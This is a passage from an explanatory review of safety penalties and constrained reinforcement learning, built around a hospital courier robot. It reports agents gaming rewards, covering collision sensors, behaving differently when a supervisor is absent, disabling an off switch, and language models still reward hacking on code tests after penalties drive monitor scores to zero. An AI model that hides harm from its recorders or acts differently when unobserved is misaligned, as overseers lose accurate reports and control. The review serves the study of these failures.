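| 5 | 120 | Parked | 0 | −30 |
| 6 | 90 | Short cut | 0.10 | +30 |

From then on λ alternates between 90 and 120, and the best policy alternates between the short cut and parking. Averaged over many rounds, the robot has a return of 5 and a collision rate of 5 per cent. But if the hospital stops training and keeps the latest policy, the robot will either always take the short cut or never move.

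The plain method also fails to settle on the cosine example. Ramirez and colleagues damped the updates by making λ depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated total. With enough damping, the method found the correct x at every limit they tested, although the amount of damping is one more setting to tune.

### Why the right multiplier may not give the right policy

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the result in its title, which seems to favour penalties. For any fixed λ, the Lagrangian's highest value is an upper bound on the best return possible within the limit, because a policy within the limit loses nothing from the λ term. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and that best return.

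For the courier, the bound is 6 at λ = 80, 5 at λ = 100 and 6 at λ = 120. The lowest is 5, which equals the return of the half-and-half mixture, so the gap is zero. If the robot had to pick one of its three policies and use it on every trip, the best allowed return would be 2 and the gap would be 3.

The theorem establishes that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit by a margin. The proof represents each policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. The set of possible occupation measures is convex, so for any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is a policy with those frequencies, and its return and cost are the same weighted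 average of the two policies' returns and costs. These intermediate policies fill in the dent in the trade-off curve where the slow careful route lies.

The cosine example doesn't contradict the theorem, because it allows only one value of x. If a coin flip determined whether x was 0 or π/2, the average sine and the average loss would both be 0.5, and that loss is lower than the 0.87 at π/6. A reinforcement learning policy can randomize in this way if its form allows it.

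Paternain and colleagues showed that restricting policies to a neural network adds only a small gap if the network can closely approximate any policy. But they point out that commonly used networks often output just an average action and perhaps a spread around it. Such a network can't represent an even split between two separate corridors.

The researchers tested the method on a grid with two bridges, one of them unsafe, where the shorter route to the goal crossed the unsafe bridge. The agent received 10 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step outside the goal, and it had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. It learned to take the longer, safe route. When they forced the policy to act the same way across large blocks of the grid, it failed to learn a successful route.

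The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which those probabilities can vary within a range and the duality gap is positive. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single point.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, published two years after the theorem, the same four researchers (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explain why a zero gap doesn't give the designer a policy. In their example, an agent has to watch two regions, spending at least a third of its time in each and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. From either region, it can stay or go to the middle. From the middle, it has to go to one of the regions. Choosing at random between the two available moves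 solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

No fixed weights make that solution the only optimal one. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step in the middle. If it earns less than 1 per step in both watched regions, it maximises reward by returning to the middle as often as it can, which is half the time. If it earns more than 1 per step in one region, and more there than in the other, it stays in that region permanently. If it earns exactly 1 per step in both, every policy earns the same reward, as the courier's mixtures do at c = 100.

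Such ties are unavoidable in many problems. An ordinary Markov decision process always has at least one optimal policy that involves no chance, but a constrained process often needs a policy that acts partly at random. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite, is a standard source for the fact about constrained processes. At the correct multiplier, the random solution and at least one policy without randomness both have the highest penalised return, so the penalty does not distinguish between them. The theorem therefore gives the best achievable return and its multiplier, but the designer still has to find the right policy among the tied ones. If only one policy is optimal at that multiplier, there is no tie to resolve.

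Calvo-Fullana and colleagues deal with ties by making the multiplier λ an extra input to the policy and continuing to update it after training. The multiplier then tracks how far the agent has fallen short of each requirement, and the agent switches behaviour as it changes. A courier built this way would take the short cut while its recent collision rate was low and park when the rate was too high. The method guarantees that the long-run averages meet the limits, with a return close to the best possible. In a larger test with four regions to watch, all 100 runs met their requirements.

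### What a single reward can express

The courier's problem is part of a wider debate about whether one number per step can represent any goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single reward. In 2021, David Silver and colleagues made a related claim, known as "reward is enough", that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

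*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that rewards that depend only on the current step cannot express every goal. One goal they cannot express is a task with two states and two actions, in which the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Two policies are acceptable, and a reward that makes both optimal must make the two actions equally good in each state. Using the same action in both states is then optimal too, although it breaks the rule. The researchers also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible. They gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward when one exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. Even if a task is expressible in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in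 all of them.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no single reward can rank all policies in the order required by a goal of the form "maximise one quantity once another has reached a threshold". The only exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when every policy already meets the threshold. This is because several rewards can be combined into one only if the goal is a fixed weighted sum of them.

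The original courier, with a careful route worth 6, shows why a weighted sum of reward and collisions can't express the 5 per cent limit. Suppose the robot takes the careful route on some trips and the short cut on the others. Under the limit, more short cuts are better until they make up two trips in seven, when the collision rate reaches 5 per cent. Any larger share is unacceptable. A penalised return changes at a constant rate as the share of short cuts grows, so it can't rise up to two sevenths and then fall.

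This result is about ranking all policies. Skalse and Abate note that if the designer only wants a particular deterministic policy to rank first, some reward always achieves that. The hospital could give the robot a reward of 20 for taking the careful route, but it would already have to know that the careful route is right, which is what it wanted training to find out. Skalse and Abate also argue that the full ranking matters because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

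In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) found five conditions on preferences that are jointly necessary and sufficient for the hypothesis to hold. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth governs how preferences carry over from one time step to the next. A hard limit breaks the axiom called independence, which says that if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C. Under the 5 per cent limit, parking is better than the short cut, which is not allowed. Suppose a coin flip decides between each of these and parking. Combining parking with parking is still just parking, which returns 0. Combining the short cut with parking gives the half-and-half mixture, which is allowed and returns 5, so the preference is reversed.

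An absolute ban can violate another axiom, continuity, which requires that some gamble between a better and a worse outcome be exactly as good as an outcome ranked between them. Someone who refuses any chance of a death, however small, in exchange for faster deliveries has no such break-even probability.

Regulators and managers set thresholds on collision rates because they can check them, and because they may not know or agree on how to weigh a collision against other outcomes. A defender of scalar reward can fairly object that ideal preferences wouldn't work this way, since it is odd to accept a collision rate of 5.0 per cent but reject 5.1 per cent whatever the benefit. A hospital that thought hard about harm might settle on a fixed penalty per collision instead. But the formal results show that a designer who has been given a threshold can't in general translate it into a fixed penalty.

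A designer can also keep using rewards by relaxing some of the restrictions on them. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) covers a class of problems, including constrained ones, that no stationary reward can express, and recasts them as a game in which the reward changes in response to the policy. The Lagrangian method similarly adjusts λ in response to the policy. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards used together can always characterise a chosen set of deterministic policies. A designer can also put the relevant history into the state, so that the reward can depend on how much harm the agent has already caused. None of this refutes Silver and colleagues' claim about where intelligence comes from, which doesn't depend on one fixed penalty being able to express every rule.

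### What a limit leaves unsolved

A limit gives the agent no incentive to be safer than the limit requires. With a penalty of 110, the original courier takes the careful route, which has a return of 6 and a collision rate of 3 per cent. Under a 5 per cent limit, the best policy takes the short cut on two trips in seven, which raises the return to about 7.1 and the collision rate to 5 per cent. If the hospital switched from the penalty to the limit, it would have two more collisions per 100 trips. If it wants a collision rate below 5 per cent, it needs a lower limit, or a penalty as well as a limit.

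A limit on average damage can also permit rare disasters. Suppose the hospital measures damage in units and allows an average of 0.05 per trip. One robot causes 1 unit of damage, such as a scuffed wall, on 5 per cent of its trips. Another causes 1,000 units, such as a crushed patient, once in 20,000 trips. Both average 0.05 and meet the limit, though the hospital might accept only the first robot.

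It is hard to make an agent cautious by rewriting its reward. Skalse and Abate proved that, for the discount factors people normally use, a new reward can't apply the usual mathematical forms of risk aversion to the old return across all possible sequences of events. Explicit limits on risk work better. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the state and penalises the agent when it breaks the constraint. This method can limit the average cost, the probability of a high total cost, or the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. Over the worst 1 per cent of trips, the first robot averages 1 unit of damage and the second averages 5, so a limit of 2 would exclude only the second.

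A stricter approach is to try to keep every run within its limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has used up its allowance. This is only useful if some worthwhile policy is certain to stay within the allowance. If the hospital allowed no collisions at all, for example, the courier would have to stay parked.

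The Lagrangian method doesn't make training safe either. The courier took the short cut for four rounds, colliding at twice the permitted rate, before λ was high enough to stop it. Ramirez and colleagues add that a network can stay within a limit on the training data and exceed it on new data, a weakness that penalties share.

Finally, the limit applies to the cost the system measures. If a bumper sensor misses half the collisions, a recorded rate of 5 per cent means a real rate of 10 per cent, and λ will stop rising too soon. An agent that can falsify the measurement can meet the limit without preventing any harm. Like a penalty, a limit also gives no protection against a harm the designer left out of C.

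## What unwanted behaviour can a correctly recorded penalty encourage?

Even if the hospital's sensors record every collision accurately, the penalty can encourage unwanted behaviour, because a collision may also change other parts of the return. For example, if a collision ends the episode, the agent avoids all the negative rewards it would have received later.

### Ending the episode early

Suppose the courier receives a penalty of 1 for every step, to encourage speed. A delivery is 20 steps away and earns a reward of 5, while a collision carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode. Delivering has a return of 5 − 20 = −15. Driving into the nearest wall has a return of −10, so the best policy is to crash.

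The agent does better by crashing whenever the crash penalty is smaller than the loss it expects from carrying on. A penalty of 16 would remove the incentive to crash on this trip, but a delivery 40 steps away would need a penalty above 35.

The end of an episode is usually modelled as a state that the agent never leaves and that always gives a reward of zero. Ending the episode therefore benefits an agent that would otherwise keep losing reward, but harms one that would otherwise keep gaining it. Suppose the hospital tries to fix the crashes by adding 2 for every step the robot keeps running. Each step now earns 1 overall, so delivering returns 25 and crashing still returns −10. But a delivery ends the episode, so the robot does better by wandering the corridors for 100 steps, which earns 100. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020)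 calls the incentive to end an episode early "termination bias" and the incentive to prolong it "survival bias".

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the same problem in plots of how different ways of controlling a simulated pendulum score. When steps had costs and the simulation stopped as soon as the pendulum left an allowed region, a false optimum appeared in which the pendulum left the region as early as possible. The researchers felt that earlier papers hadn't emphasised this danger enough, and they suggest combining early stopping with positive rewards instead of costs.

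Several robot and animation projects follow that pattern. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) gives a reward of 1 while the robot stays within set bounds and multiplies it by an efficiency score between 0 and 1, so an inefficient step earns little but never a negative reward. In *DeepMimic* (2018), a simulated character that falls gets zero reward for the rest of the episode, which deters falling as long as staying upright earns more than zero. *CaT* (2024) uses a softer version for legged robots, in which a violation multiplies all future rewards by 1 − δ, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the size of the violation. If the robot's expected future reward is 20, a δ of 0.25 lowers it to 15. If it is −20, the same violation raises it to −15, so this method also depends on positive rewards.

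LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, the settings page of a training framework, lists an option to use only positive rewards, which is on by default. If software does this by raising negative totals to zero, further penalties have no effect once a step's total has reached zero, and a hard collision may reduce the reward no more than a light one.

Another remedy is to give every episode the same length. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did this for simulated robots, using a penalty in place of the rule that ended an episode after a fall, so that the agent could not get hints about the task from the endings. A fixed length also stops the agent from avoiding step penalties by crashing. If the crashed courier kept losing 1 per step for the full 20 steps, the return from crashing would be −30, and delivering would have the higher return.

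Episodes also end when time runs out, and a learning algorithm that treats a time-out like a fall wrongly estimates the value of the last few steps. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had the algorithm estimate the reward that would have followed a time-out, which raised the total reward by about 10 to 20 per cent.

Penalising the end of an episode can also discourage a robot from attempting risky movements. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes a legged robot whose two main objectives were to follow speed commands and to avoid ending its episode. With only the basic reward for following commands, the robot never learned to cross gaps.

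### Putting off the task

An agent can also reduce a penalty by delaying it. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trained a legged robot with a reward for being at a target at the end of the episode and penalties throughout for collisions, joint forces and abrupt movements. Walking incurs larger penalties than standing still, and discounting makes later penalties count for less. The robot therefore had an incentive to stand still first and walk later, so the researchers added a penalty for stalling.

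Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step of a 20-step walk, with a discount factor of 0.99. The total discounted penalty is about 18.2 if the agent starts walking immediately and about 11.0 if it waits 50 steps first. The reward comes at the same time either way, so waiting increases the agent's discounted return by about 7.

The researchers also had to prevent robots from leaping at the target just before the simulation reset. Such a leap would earn the reward in simulation but wreck a real machine.

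### Survival and early ending in imitation learning

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert, and its reward comes from a discriminator, a second network that estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined two common ways of turning D into a reward. The formula −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it encourages long episodes, while log D is never positive and encourages short ones.

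Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first problem with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while another policy goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The backward step gives almost no reward, since the expert never takes it, but it lets the agent collect the reward for the first step again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route scores higher only if the reward for the first step is less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the last. Kostrikov and colleagues put this ratio at about 63 per cent for a fully trained discriminator, so an agent with this reward does better by going round the loop than by copying the expert.

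These biases can also make an algorithm look better than it is. If the task is to stay upright, a reward that is always positive encourages the right behaviour whatever the discriminator has learned. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore includes two test tasks in which the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or finish early. The reward for each step is 1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a fixed bias does well on one and badly on the other.

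To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues also learn a reward for the end state, using the discriminator to estimate whether the expert would have ended there. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that this may not be enough if an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. The courier's episode can end with a delivery or a crash, and a single shared value for ending would give both the same reward.

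### Reward shaping

Designers often guide learning with extra rewards, a practice called reward shaping. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give an example in which a bicycle loses 1 point per step and gets 100 at its goal. A designer then adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so without discounting the best policy is to circle forever. The slides also quote a real case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

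Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever it moves from s to s′. If the end state has a potential of zero, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel when the payments are added up with discounting. The total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same total, so the best policies stay the best. For the bicycle, this form pays 3 for a step forward and charges 3 for a step back, so going round in a circle gains nothing.

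Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, a designer can safely change the rewards only in this form or by multiplying them all by a positive number. Any other change can make a worse policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described every change that preserves the optimal policies in a particular task.

A safety penalty with this guarantee would not work, because its purpose is to change which policy is best. Suppose the hospital gives the state "in a collision" a potential of −c and every other state a potential of zero. Without discounting, the courier loses c when it hits someone and gets c back when it drives on, so the short cut still returns 10 and the careful route still returns 6. To change which policy is best, the hospital must not give c back. But then the theorem no longer rules out unintended changes, such as the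 early crash.

Potential-based shaping can't remove the incentive to crash early either. Suppose each state's potential is minus the number of steps left to the delivery, so the start has a potential of −20. A courier that delivers gains 20 from shaping, which raises its return from −15 to 5. A courier that crashes at once also gains 20, because it moves from a potential of −20 to the end state's zero. Its return rises from −10 to 10, so crashing still gives the higher return. If the hospital instead adds a reward of 1 for each step closer but nothing for a crash, the return is 5 for delivering and −10 for crashing. This extra reward can change the best policy because it isn't potential-based.

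### Impact penalties

The penalties so far apply to events on a list, such as collisions. An impact penalty applies to changes to the environment in general, so the designer doesn't have to name every vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, break it into two choices. The baseline is the state the designer compares the world with, and the deviation measure is a number for how far the world is from that baseline. At each step the agent receives

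R′ = R − c × d(s; b),

where s is the current state, b is the baseline, d is the deviation measure and c is the penalty coefficient.

The penalty is meant to stop an agent from breaking a vase to save a second, but to let it break eggs if its task is to make an omelette, so the omelette's reward has to outweigh the penalty for the eggs. As with the collision penalty, if c is too large, the agent does nothing.

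If a side-effect penalty uses the obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, it can penalize the agent for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached, so the penalty applies even though the agent did nothing. The agent can avoid it by taking the sushi off the belt. Preventing a harmless change that someone else would have caused is called interference. A hospital courier agent with the same penalty might take away a patient's lunch to stop the patient from eating it.

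A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the agent can gain by undoing its own good work, which is called offsetting. Suppose the courier earns 6 for delivering a medicine, then loses 0.2 at every step while the medicine is somewhere it wouldn't otherwise have been. With ten steps left, leaving it there returns 6 − 2 = 4. Taking it back after one step returns 6 − 0.2 = 5.8. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back and lets it break.

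Their preferred baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. With this baseline, the courier loses 0.2 once, when it delivers the medicine, and would be penalised again for taking it back. To catch delayed harm, such as putting a vase on a conveyor belt that will later break it, the method has to compare what would happen after the action with what would happen if the agent did nothing.

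This baseline works only if doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of driving on a winding road, where the car crashes if the driver does nothing. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Measuring how much has changed

A simple deviation measure asks whether the agent can get back to the baseline. The trouble is that breaking one vase makes this impossible, so breaking a hundred costs no more. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss of access over all possible states:

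d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

N is the number of states, and R(y; x) measures how easily the agent can get from state y to state x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. Suppose a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one, it can reach only two, so the deviation is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the deviation is 0.75. The simple measure gives 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or both.

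*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced a related penalty for actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, which can be random. Smashing a vase lowers the best possible score on any goal that needs the vase.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and measures in gridworlds, with 20 runs for each combination. They tried eight penalty coefficients from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour, so the failures don't come from a badly tuned coefficient. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone, but both relative reachability and attainable utility made it interfere when the baseline was the starting state. When the baseline was doing nothing since the start, most versions of the penalty produced offsetting. In the gridworld where the agent has to move a box to reach its goal, the simple measure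 failed to keep the box out of the corner with any baseline. Either relative reachability or attainable utility, when combined with the latest-action baseline, avoided all of these problems.

Another test let the agent disable its own off switch. With the baseline of doing nothing since the start, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only lost opportunities, but not when it also covered gains. However, penalising gains can discourage useful changes.

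### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent walks around the grid, adding and removing cells. It must create patterns in blue squares or remove red patterns, then leave by an exit. Green patterns are fragile and earn no reward, so a careless agent destroys them. Some levels also contain "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random.

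The researchers measured side effects by comparing the board after the agent had acted with the board as it would have been without the agent. Each comparison covered 1,000 successive states, because a single snapshot of a random pattern gives little information. The agent never received this score. It trained with a simpler penalty, which subtracted c from its reward for each cell that changed from its starting state and added c back if the cell returned to that state.

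On boards without spawners, a larger penalty bought some safety at a high price. In the creation task, raising c from 0 to 2 cut damage to green patterns from 0.35 to 0.13 of the possible maximum, but the share of the task completed fell from 0.48 to 0.27. The results for removing red patterns near spawners were stranger:

| c | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disruption of yellow patterns |
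|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Chance alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1. With penalties of 0.5 and 1.0, the agents interfered on a large scale, destroying new yellow patterns to bring the board back towards its starting state. At 1.5, they did almost nothing. The penalty also discouraged agents from finishing levels. Training ran one level after another, and agents incurred heavy penalties soon after starting each new level with spawners, so leaving a level exposed them to new penalties. The average time spent on a level rose from 131 steps with no penalty to 988 with a penalty of 0.5, close to the limit of 1,000.

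Some of the poor performance arose because random penalties obscured the task reward, which made learning harder. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated machines, where rare, very large speed penalties made returns hard to predict, and capping the penalties helped.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports further trials of the penalty size, c, in SafeLife. In the task of creating patterns near spawners, every agent scored worse on task, speed and side effects combined than an agent that never moved. In the task of removing patterns, side effects fell only after c had passed about 0.35 and performance had collapsed, so no value of c gave a good compromise between the two.

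Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, had better results in SafeLife with attainable utility preservation. Their reward was

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (c/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where n is the number of extra goals, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return on goal i after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. They used only one extra goal, which had nothing to do with green cells. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, and that number became the reward for the extra goal.

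| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, few green patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Creation, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Creation near spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Removal, no spawners | About the same | About 75% |

An agent trained with the simple starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than one trained with Turner and colleagues' method in two of the three tasks without spawners, though it earned less reward. When there were spawners, it usually earned no reward. Turner and colleagues' method is better where the world changes by itself, because a penalty for differences from the starting state encourages the agent to interfere with those changes.

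In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent's behaviour depended on the penalty coefficient. At 0.5, five times the default, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. They mostly trained and tested each agent on the same eight levels. When they used more levels, side effects tended to rise, although agents trained with even the worst version of their method caused fewer than an agent with no penalty. They had expected using more extra goals to help, as it had in earlier gridworlds, but using four or eight worked poorly, and they couldn't explain why.

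## What happens when the penalty depends on what is recorded?

The hospital wants its robot to avoid hitting people, but a safety penalty changes the robot's reward only when a sensor detects a collision. If some harm can go unrecorded, an agent can avoid the penalty either by causing less harm or by causing the same harm in ways that are recorded less often, and training reinforces whichever leaves it with more reward.

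### Covering the collision sensor

Suppose the original courier, whose careful route returns 6, can push a loose flap over its collision sensor before it sets off. This takes a little time, which lowers its return by 0.5. With the sensor covered, the robot still hits someone on 10 per cent of its short-cut trips, but no collision reaches the log, so the short cut returns 9.5 whatever the penalty coefficient is.

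| c | Best policy with the sensor uncovered | Its return | Short cut with the sensor covered | Gain from covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short cut | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | Short cut | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 110 | Careful route | 2.7 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| 250 | Parked | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The concealed short cut returns 9.5 and the open one returns 10 − 0.10c, so the concealed one is better when c is above 5. It is better than the careful route at every c, because the careful route never returns more than 6. Raising the penalty therefore strengthens the incentive to conceal until c reaches 200. Beyond that, parking is the best open policy and the gain from concealment stays at 9.5.

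A coefficient of 110 used to produce the careful route. Now it produces an average of ten collisions per 100 trips, none of which are logged. The empty log looks better than the three collisions that a robot would record if it took the careful route and logged every collision. A safety filter that relied on the same sensor would also miss the unlogged collisions.

Ordinary sensor faults are easier to deal with. If the sensor misses half of all collisions at random, whatever the robot does, this has the same effect as halving c. The hospital can double c to compensate, and the careful route earns the highest return for c between about 114 and 400. Covering the sensor is worse because the robot's choice determines which collisions go unrecorded.

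### A supervisor who is sometimes absent

Recording can also fail without any action by the agent. Leike and colleagues built a gridworld in which the short path to the goal crosses a yellow tile. The agent gets the usual rewards for reaching the goal quickly. Stepping on the tile incurs a penalty of 30, but only if a supervisor is present. A coin flip at the start of each episode decides whether the supervisor is present, and the agent can observe the result.

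The designer wants the agent to take the long path every time, so the hidden safety score subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. Both learning algorithms tested, A2C and Rainbow, learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent, because crossing the tile in those episodes earned them the most reward.

The result depends on whether the agent can tell the two situations apart. If the hospital counted collisions on a random half of trips and the courier couldn't tell which half, doubling c would restore the original incentive. If the courier could tell, the short cut would return 10 on every uncounted trip, whatever the value of c.

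Leike and colleagues compare an agent that behaves differently when supervised to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. They suggest randomised inspections, which give the agent a constant incentive to behave as if the supervisor were there. They also suggest penalising any statistical dependence between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence, but this requires a measure of supervision that the agent can't influence.

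### Tampering with the signal

Covering a sensor is a form of signal tampering, in which the agent changes the information that determines its reward. Leike and colleagues isolate this behaviour in another gridworld, where the agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. Each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The agent can walk from plant to plant and water them, or it can step into a cell containing a bucket. The bucket goes over its head and makes every plant look watered while the plants dry out.

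Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes. Leike and colleagues concede that this may seem an unfair test. The agent cannot tell from the reward that the bucket is a trick and not, say, a switch for an automatic sprinkler. But this is also the designer's difficulty, because a false reading earns the same reward as a real improvement.

One response is to give the agent several sources of information about reward. Leike and colleagues describe 2017 work by Tom Everitt and others on "decoupled" reinforcement learning, in which an agent can learn the reward of a state without being in it. If a reading in one place is false, evidence from elsewhere can contradict it, and the agent can then discard the reading. This works only if the agent has other sources that it hasn't also corrupted.

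The hospital could instead penalise the tampering itself. With c at 110, the expected penalty for covering the sensor would have to exceed 6.8 per trip. If a camera detected the flap only half the time, the penalty for each detection would have to exceed 13.6, and the agent would then have an incentive to cover the camera too. The problem is worse if the agent can alter the mechanism that implements its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) notes that the altered mechanism might no longer punish the agent for the alteration.

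### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the agent's incentive to influence a chosen part of the environment, instead of penalizing the agent for influencing it. They call this part the delicate state, Z. It is hard to write a good reward for, and deliberate interference with it can easily do harm. Their main example is the preferences of people who use a content recommendation system. The system could improve its own score by making those preferences more predictable.

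An agent has an incentive to control Z if its action can affect Z and Z can affect its reward. In a diagram of causes, this is a path from action to Z to reward. The method leaves the real environment alone and cuts the path in the calculation used for training. Write U(a, z) for the return when the agent takes action a and the delicate state takes the value z. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

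U(a, Z(a)),

where Z(a) is what the delicate state becomes after action a. A path-specific objective replaces this with

U(a, Z(ā)),

where ā is a default action chosen by the designer. The agent's action still affects everything else, but the calculation uses the delicate state that would have followed from the default.

For the courier, Z is the condition of the sensor and the default is to leave the flap alone. The concealed short cut now scores 9.5 − 0.10c, because the calculation counts the collisions an uncovered sensor would have recorded. That is 0.5 less than the open short cut for any value of c, so covering the sensor only lowers the score. With c at 110, the careful route is the best policy again.

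The method asks a lot of the designer:

- The designer has to identify the delicate state in advance. If the robot can also delete entries from the log, and the designer put only the sensor in Z, the incentive to delete them remains.
- The default has to be a good one. If the default were a covered sensor, the calculation would ignore every collision.
- The designer needs a causal model that can predict what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't supply these effects beyond a single time step. The hospital can't read the missing collisions from a covered sensor, so it would need a simulator or some other way to estimate them.
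- The delicate state has to be stable, meaning that accidental influence on it is unlikely to do harm. The objective removes the reason to interfere but doesn't tell the agent to take care.

The last condition separates this method from an impact penalty. If the careful route passed through a steamy kitchen that fogged the sensor, an impact penalty could discourage the robot from taking it. A path-specific objective would not, because fogging the sensor doesn't change the robot's score. Proving that a system is stable in this sense is an open problem.

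### Penalising detected cheating in language models

Developers train language models to write code by rewarding answers that pass automatic tests. A model can earn this reward by solving the problem or by reward hacking, which here means exploiting a weakness in the tests. One remedy is to run a detector on each attempt and subtract reward when it flags cheating, so the detector's output becomes the recorded harm. The detector may be another language model that reads the answer, or a probe, a small classifier that takes the first model's internal activity as input.

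Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising flagged reasoning can remove the visible sign of cheating but leave the behaviour in place. Zhou and Tao (2026) cite this result in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, and their own experiment shows that the detector's score may reveal little after such a penalty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems with one visible test, which determined the reward, and two held-out tests, which showed whether the program worked. Two versions of a penalty were based on a score for how early in its reasoning the model settled on its answer, because the usual way to cheat on this task was available from the start.

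They ran each version three times, changing only the random seed. All six runs ended with a median suspicion score of zero. In three of them, between 9 and 16 per cent of attempts passed the visible test but failed a held-out one. In the other three, the figure was between 88 and 94 per cent, not far below the 98 per cent in a run without any penalty. Six runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but they show that either can occur with a score of zero.

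A third detector, a probe, failed because the training software read it at a different position in the text from the one where the researchers had validated it. At that position, its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. All three runs with this probe ended with cheating on 95 to 97 per cent of attempts. Only the held-out tests showed whether a penalty was working.

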